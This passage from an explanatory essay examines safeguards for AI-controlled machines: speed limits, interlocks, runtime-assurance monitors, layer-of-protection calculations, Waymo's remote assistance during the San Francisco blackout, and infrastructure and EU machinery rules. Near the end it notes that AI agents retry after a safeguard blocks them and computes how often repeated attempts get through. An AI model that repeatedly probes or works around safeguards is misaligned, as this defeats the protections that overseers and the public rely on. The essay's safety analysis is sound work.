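People who are less worried can point out that most machines do one job in a known setting, while users can ask a chatbot about anything. So engineers can list what could go wrong with a machine, test for it and add safeguards. Regulators have also supervised dangerous machines for a long time.

Volvo's emergency braking supports this view. It had a narrow purpose, independent organisations tested it on tracks, and it would probably have prevented the Tempe crash or made it much less severe. Uber's more ambitious system was also narrow in some respects. It would start only on roads Uber had already mapped, and Uber allowed testing only at speeds up to 45 miles per hour and never in heavy rain or snow.

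Testing and regulation gave less protection in Tempe. Uber's cars had driven the crash route about 50,000 times, but the company hadn't dealt with the risk of people crossing outside a crosswalk. The federal government had only voluntary guidance, not safety rules, for assessing automated driving systems. The 737 MAX is harder for the optimists to explain, because aviation has detailed rules and highly trained supervisors. MCAS had a narrow function and was certified, but its safety assessment relied on a mistaken assumption about pilots, and 346 people died.

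The argument is weaker still for general-purpose models, because nobody can list everything a robot might meet when told to "tidy the kitchen", whether a sleeping cat, a toddler's toy or an unlabelled bottle of bleach. Barrett and colleagues point out that traditional hazard analysis works best when a system behaves predictably and has fixed objectives, and AI models may meet neither condition. According to Carlucci and colleagues, general-purpose AI also has no established risk-management standard.

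Carlucci and colleagues warn that when a company replaces the model behind an agent, the agent's behaviour can change overnight while the monitoring remains set up for the old model. A robot could likewise start moving differently after its model is replaced, even if its arms, motors and brakes are the same ones that passed last year's tests.

Developers can recover some of the benefits of a narrow machine by routing a general-purpose model's commands through a simpler controller. The controller might limit how fast a robot's arm moves or how hard its hand grips, whatever the model commands. These limits would prevent many injuries, but they apply to individual movements rather than their combined result. A robot could put a plastic bowl on a hot stove slowly and gently enough to stay within every limit.

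## What protects people when no supervisor can react in time?

When a machine can do harm faster than a person can respond, engineers build the response into the machine. A household fuse, for example, melts and cuts off the current before anyone could smell burning, whichever appliance caused the fault. An AI-controlled machine needs the same kind of protection, because a supervisor with two to four seconds to react, as in Tempe, can't be its main safeguard.

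### Limits, interlocks and emergency stops

Suppose a bakery uses an AI-controlled robot arm to move hot trays from an oven to a cooling rack while people work nearby.

The engineers start by limiting what the arm can do. They cap its speed and choose a motor too weak to crush a hand. The energy of a moving arm rises with the square of its speed, so at half the speed it hits someone with a quarter of the energy. The weak motor is the more dependable limit because no command can make it stronger. A speed cap in software is dependable only if it runs separately from the AI model and the model cannot change it.

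An interlock protects people who come too close to the arm. When someone opens the gate around it, a switch cuts the motor's power, whatever the model is commanding. This takes a fraction of a second and doesn't require anyone to notice danger. But a baker who has to open the gate forty times a shift may tape the switch down. Uber did something similar when it turned off the Volvo's emergency braking during its tests.

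An emergency stop is a button that a person presses, so it works only if that person sees the problem in time. EU machinery law treats it as a backup to other safeguards, never a substitute for them. Releasing the button must not by itself restart the machine. Engineers also have to decide how the machine stops. If the bakery's robot arm goes limp when it loses power, it may drop a hot tray on someone's feet. Braking the arm under power before switching it off may be safer.

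### A simple controller that takes over

Fixed limits can be wasteful. A warehouse cart limited to walking pace is slow even in an empty corridor. Runtime assurance lets a complex controller work freely until the machine nears a safety limit, then switches to a simpler one.

1. The complex controller, which may be an AI model, proposes a command.
2. A monitor calculates whether the machine could still reach safety after carrying out that command.
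3. If it could, the command goes ahead. If not, a simple backup controller takes over and, in the cart's case, applies the brakes.

Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup, but not understand everything the AI model might do. Both parts do so little that engineers can test them thoroughly or even prove mathematically that they work.

The switch has to happen well before the machine reaches the limit. A cart needs this much room to stop:

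*distance = speed × response time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)*

Suppose the cart travels at 2 metres per second, the monitor and brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, and braking reduces the speed by 2 metres per second every second. The cart travels 0.6 metres before the brakes act and another metre before it stops, so it needs 1.6 metres in all. At 4 metres per second, it needs 5.2 metres. If the monitor still started to respond only when the cart was 1.6 metres from the wall, the cart would hit the wall.

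A wet floor might halve the braking rate, which raises the slower cart's stopping distance to 2.6 metres. Engineers therefore have to assume the worst floor the cart is likely to cross, so the backup will often brake unnecessarily. Operators may then loosen the settings to get more work done. The monitor also depends on its sensors. If they can't detect a glass door, even a perfectly verified backup won't brake for it.

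### What people still do

With these layers, people still do the work, but at times when they don't have to react as fast as the machine. In the bakery, an engineer sets the speed and force limits. A manager authorises the arm to run after checking that the gate and its switch work. An operator handles exceptions, such as a tray jammed in the oven. After an automatic stop, someone finds the cause and restores service.

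Restarting is probably the easiest of these tasks to do badly. If flour on a sensor stops the arm ten times a week, staff will learn to wipe the sensor and restart the arm. If a cracked joint causes the next stop, they will probably do the same. This is a slower form of approval fatigue, and the remedy is to fix the cause of the false stops.

### How process industries calculate protection

Chemical plants and refineries have long combined automatic safeguards with human ones. Their engineers use a method called layer of protection analysis to estimate how much protection the combination gives. They multiply how often a dangerous event begins by each layer's probability of failing when needed.

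Suppose pressure starts to rise dangerously in a tank once every ten years. An operator should respond to an alarm, an interlock should shut off the flow, and a relief valve should release the pressure.

| Stage | Chance of failure | Pressure gets past this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure starts to rise | – | Once in 10 years |
| Operator responds to the alarm | 1 in 10 | Once in 100 years |
| Interlock shuts off the flow | 1 in 100 | Once in 10,000 years |
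| Relief valve opens | 1 in 100 | Once in 1 million years |

Once in a million years sounds negligible, but an industry with 10,000 such tanks should expect an accident about once a century.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the operator's alarm and the interlock both rely on one pressure sensor, which fails on 1 demand in 100. When it fails, neither layer can work. When it works, both still fail together on 1 demand in 1,000, as before. Their joint failure rate is therefore:

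*0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011*

Without the sensor's failures it was 0.001. Harm becomes eleven times likelier, or about once in 91,000 years.

Better training would hardly help, because the operator would still depend on the faulty sensor. Even if she never made a mistake, the figure would improve only to once in 100,000 years. Giving each layer its own equally unreliable sensor would improve it to about once in 460,000 years. The 737 MAX had the same weakness of relying on a shared sensor, which misled both the software and the pilots.

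Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors* lists three conditions besides independence: a layer must be able to prevent the harm, staff must maintain it, and somebody must have evidence for the failure rate the plant claims.

### How much protection does a human response count for?

The example makes the usual assumption that the operator fails on 1 demand in 10. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives this as the typical figure for a well-designed system. Plants can claim a lower failure rate if they take exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keep checking them. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* suggests putting alarms with such claims in a separate class. Some companies don't count human responses as protection at all, because error rates are hard to estimate and measure.

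A plant can't assume 1 in 10 for just any operator. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, accept the figure without further calculation only if none of these is true:

- the operator has less than 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act;
- she has no explicit criteria and instructions for responding;
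- a critical or emergency response involves several people;
- nothing tells her whether her action has worked.

If any of them is true, the plant needs a more detailed prediction or data from its own site.

Bridges and colleagues also say the operator should usually have more than 10 minutes to respond if she has to go out into the plant, and more than 5 if she can do everything from the control room. The time allowed for her response should be at most half the time the process takes to go from the first deviation to the accident. So if pressure in a tank becomes dangerous in eight minutes, she gets at most four, which is less than either minimum, and the engineers should rely on something else.

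An operator doesn't count as a safeguard against her own mistake, because whatever caused it, such as tiredness or bad instructions, may still be affecting her. Plants also have to show, through drills or other evidence, that staff respond correctly in the time available.

Bridges and colleagues, who are consultants, favour human responses where they are suitable, because a person can recognise a false alarm and prevent an unnecessary shutdown, which an interlock can't do. Their rules still exclude many of the supervisors that people rely on to control AI. The safety driver in Tempe had seconds rather than minutes. Braking for a pedestrian is a practised reflex that needs little diagnosis, though, whereas an operator may have to work out why a pressure is rising. Boeing's four-second assumption is a fairer comparison, because the 737 MAX pilots also had to diagnose a fault.

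Software reviewers also seem less reliable than human operators are usually assumed to be. Anthropic's testers failed to refuse about 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. In the tank example, an operator who performed that badly would make an accident nearly nine times as likely as one with the assumed reliability.

A failure rate per demand also applies only if the operator can attend to each demand. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* treats nuisance alarms and alarm floods, in which many alarms sound at once, as performance problems for this layer. An operator who handles one alarm well may miss the important one among two hundred. Remote staff for driverless cars have already faced a similar problem.

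### Remote assistance for driverless cars

A driverless car has to avoid collisions by itself because nobody outside it could react in time. Companies use remote staff for situations the car can't resolve confidently, such as an unusual road closure.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its remote staff don't continuously watch any car. They answer requests from the cars, and the driving system can use or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half work in the United States and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

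The staff handle exceptions and don't have to spot danger, so the ratio of one to 43 matters less than how many cars need help at the same moment. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who investigated seven companies, Waymo said that its staff take seconds to answer on average. The cars resolve most questions themselves before anyone replies. Waymo also has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February it had never used the tool outside training.

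Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, doesn't let its staff steer, brake or accelerate remotely. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

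None of the seven companies would disclose how often remote staff intervene, so outsiders can't judge how much the cars depend on them. All seven said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus while the bus's stop sign was extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The car's ability to reject advice is supposed to be a second layer of protection, but it is least likely to help when the car has requested advice because its software can't interpret the scene.

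Transmission delays, which averaged about 100 to 300 milliseconds, are another concern in the senator's report. These delays would matter a great deal if staff were steering at speed, but a shortage of staff is a bigger concern for advice that takes seconds to give.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some blocked traffic while they waited.

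According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Someone had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself. Waymo was also slow to answer the city's emergency staff, who in one case waited almost an hour. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

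Such a system can quickly go from having spare capacity to receiving more requests than its staff can handle. Suppose a company has 1,200 cars and 60 remote staff, each request takes 30 seconds to answer, and a car stays where it is until it gets a reply.

On a normal day, each car drives for 30 minutes between requests, and only about 20 of the staff are busy. During a power cut, each car reaches a dark signal after every two minutes of driving and asks for confirmation. The staff can answer 120 requests a minute, so each of the 1,200 cars gets an answer every ten minutes. It drives for two of those minutes and stands still for the other eight. The company would need 240 staff to clear the queue, four times as many as it has. Waymo's real delays should have been shorter, since its cars can resolve many questions without help from staff.

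Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, because each car did roughly what Waymo had designed it to do, and the trouble came from hundreds of them doing it together. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

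The power cut also resembles the shared sensor in the tank example. It put out the traffic signals, which left cars needing help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it also knocked out mobile phone networks, and cars need a data connection to reach remote staff. A company that treats busy junctions and lost connections as separate rare events will underestimate how often they happen together.

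Waymo's main remedy is to give cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Fewer requests will shorten the queue, but a person will also check fewer of the decisions. This may well be safe, given how many dark signals the cars crossed successfully, but Waymo hasn't published enough for outsiders to tell.

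At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had also trained its hotline staff better and begun to prioritise urgent problems. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would increase its capacity to respond. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to set rules for remote assistance. Regulators could ask companies to show how their staff would cope if a large part of the fleet needed help at once, since a rule based on the average number of cars per worker would not account for such a surge.

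### When stopping is dangerous

A stopped car is usually safer than a moving one, so a robotaxi normally stops when its software can't handle a situation. The ambulance in San Francisco shows the limits of this fallback. Axios warns that hundreds of stopped cars could get in the way after an earthquake or during a wildfire. Whether stopping is safe depends on where the machine is and what is happening around it.

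Some systems can stop safely if people prepare for it. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that pause trading. Narayanan and Kapoor cite these as an example of regulating a dangerous use of automation in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A pause costs traders money, but a market can close for a few minutes because it already closes every night.

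An aircraft can't pause in the air, so if the monitor finds a fault in the main controller, the backup has to fly well enough to reach a runway. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a system that does part of this job when the pilot is in trouble. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It has to act late enough not to interfere with deliberate low flying, but early enough for the aircraft to recover.

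On a power grid, shutting equipment down can itself be dangerous, because generators have to match the demand for electricity from one second to the next. If an AI controller shuts down a power station as a precaution, other stations and lines have to carry its load. Some may overload and disconnect, which adds to the load on the rest, and the failures can spread into a regional blackout. When supply falls too far below demand, grid operators or automatic relays cut off selected districts to keep the power on in others. People have to decide in advance which districts to cut off first and which hospitals to keep connected, because nobody could decide that in the seconds available.

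When no supervisor can react in time, an off switch for the AI is useful only if something else can take over immediately. The backup could be a conventional controller or a trained crew, with its own sensors and its own way to operate the equipment. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots apparently switched off the automatic commands but still struggled to control the aircraft.

### Guidance for infrastructure and rules for machinery

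*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) addresses this problem. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from the US and six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that run physical processes, such as treating water or operating a dam's gates.

The agencies are most definite about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The models can invent plausible but false information, and the agencies doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. They report that plants typically use simpler predictive models close to the machinery and language models in the business offices, possibly with data exported from the plant. They recommend sending data out of the plant's network so that the AI system has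 no permanent connection into it.

Where AI does take part in control, operators should:

- limit active control by AI without a human in the loop;
- set thresholds at which the plant goes back to conventional automation or manual control;
- plan how to bypass or replace the AI system when it fails;
- train staff to check its output against other sensors, or their own senses.

The advice about keeping a human in the loop is the weakest part of the guidance. The same document warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, that false alarms distract staff, and that people lose manual skills when they rely on AI, so an operator can't be the only protection. The thresholds and fallback systems would help much more because they can work without one. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires.

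The EU's Machinery Regulation will be binding. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Its requirements for machines whose behaviour can evolve by itself and that work with some autonomy go beyond the usual guards and emergency stops:

- the control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space;
- people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe;
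- software that performs a safety function must allow a record of its safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year.

An independent body has to assess safety components that use machine learning in this way, so the manufacturer can't certify them itself. A remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine must be able to receive information and stop the machine or move it to a safe position.

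This is more concrete than Article 14 of the AI Act, which mainly asks for systems that people can oversee. A movement limit works even when the supervisor is away. But the regulation doesn't cover aircraft or ordinary road vehicles, which have their own rules. People could also disagree about whether its phrase "self-evolving behaviour" covers a model that has finished learning before the machine goes on sale.

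### Are limits for known hazards enough for a general-purpose model?

Limits on a machine's speed, force, temperature and working area can protect people from hazards that nobody predicted. For example, an engineer who caps the energy of a robot's arm doesn't have to list everything the arm might hit. The cap makes every collision milder, whether the model misread an instruction, mistook a child for a chair or had a fault its developer had never seen.

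But these limits don't prevent dangers that come from what a robot handles rather than how it moves. For example, a robot could pour bleach into a bucket of acidic cleaner, which would release a toxic gas. To detect this danger, a monitor would have to recognise the liquids and predict what happens when they mix, so it would probably be a complex AI model too. Engineers could not verify it the way they can verify a controller that only applies the brakes.

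The layer calculation also becomes much less useful. Carlucci and colleagues considered multiplying probabilities in this way to estimate the risk of losing control of an AI system, and found that the method failed at every stage. Nobody has an established way to divide the possible failures into steps. There is no base rate for catastrophic cases because none has happened, and tests of how models tend to behave are still immature.

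An AI agent can also test a layer of protection much more often than a chemical process does. Pressure in the tank tests the relief valve very rarely. An agent that fails at one approach may try another a minute later, as OpenAI's agents did in July. If a safeguard fails on 1 attempt in 100 and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is about 63%. That chance could be higher if the agent learns from its failures. And when a company installs the same model in 10,000 robots, a fault in the model may appear in all of them on the same day.

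Somebody also has to update the limits as models change. Carlucci and colleagues checked whether AI developers' published safety frameworks and the relevant laws assign this job. They found descriptions of access controls and restricted environments, but not of who writes the policies that these enforce. They found one named authority who could expand a model's deployment, but nobody named as having the power to pause or restrict it. The companies may have assigned these jobs internally without saying so.

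Simple limits still work well when a few measurable quantities determine how much harm a machine can do. Otherwise, the most reliable option is to give the machine a narrower job, as the Machinery Regulation does by requiring a defined task and movement space. For a kitchen robot, "load the dishwasher" might be a defined task, but "tidy the kitchen" is too broad. The robot's owner can also lock the cupboard that holds the bleach.
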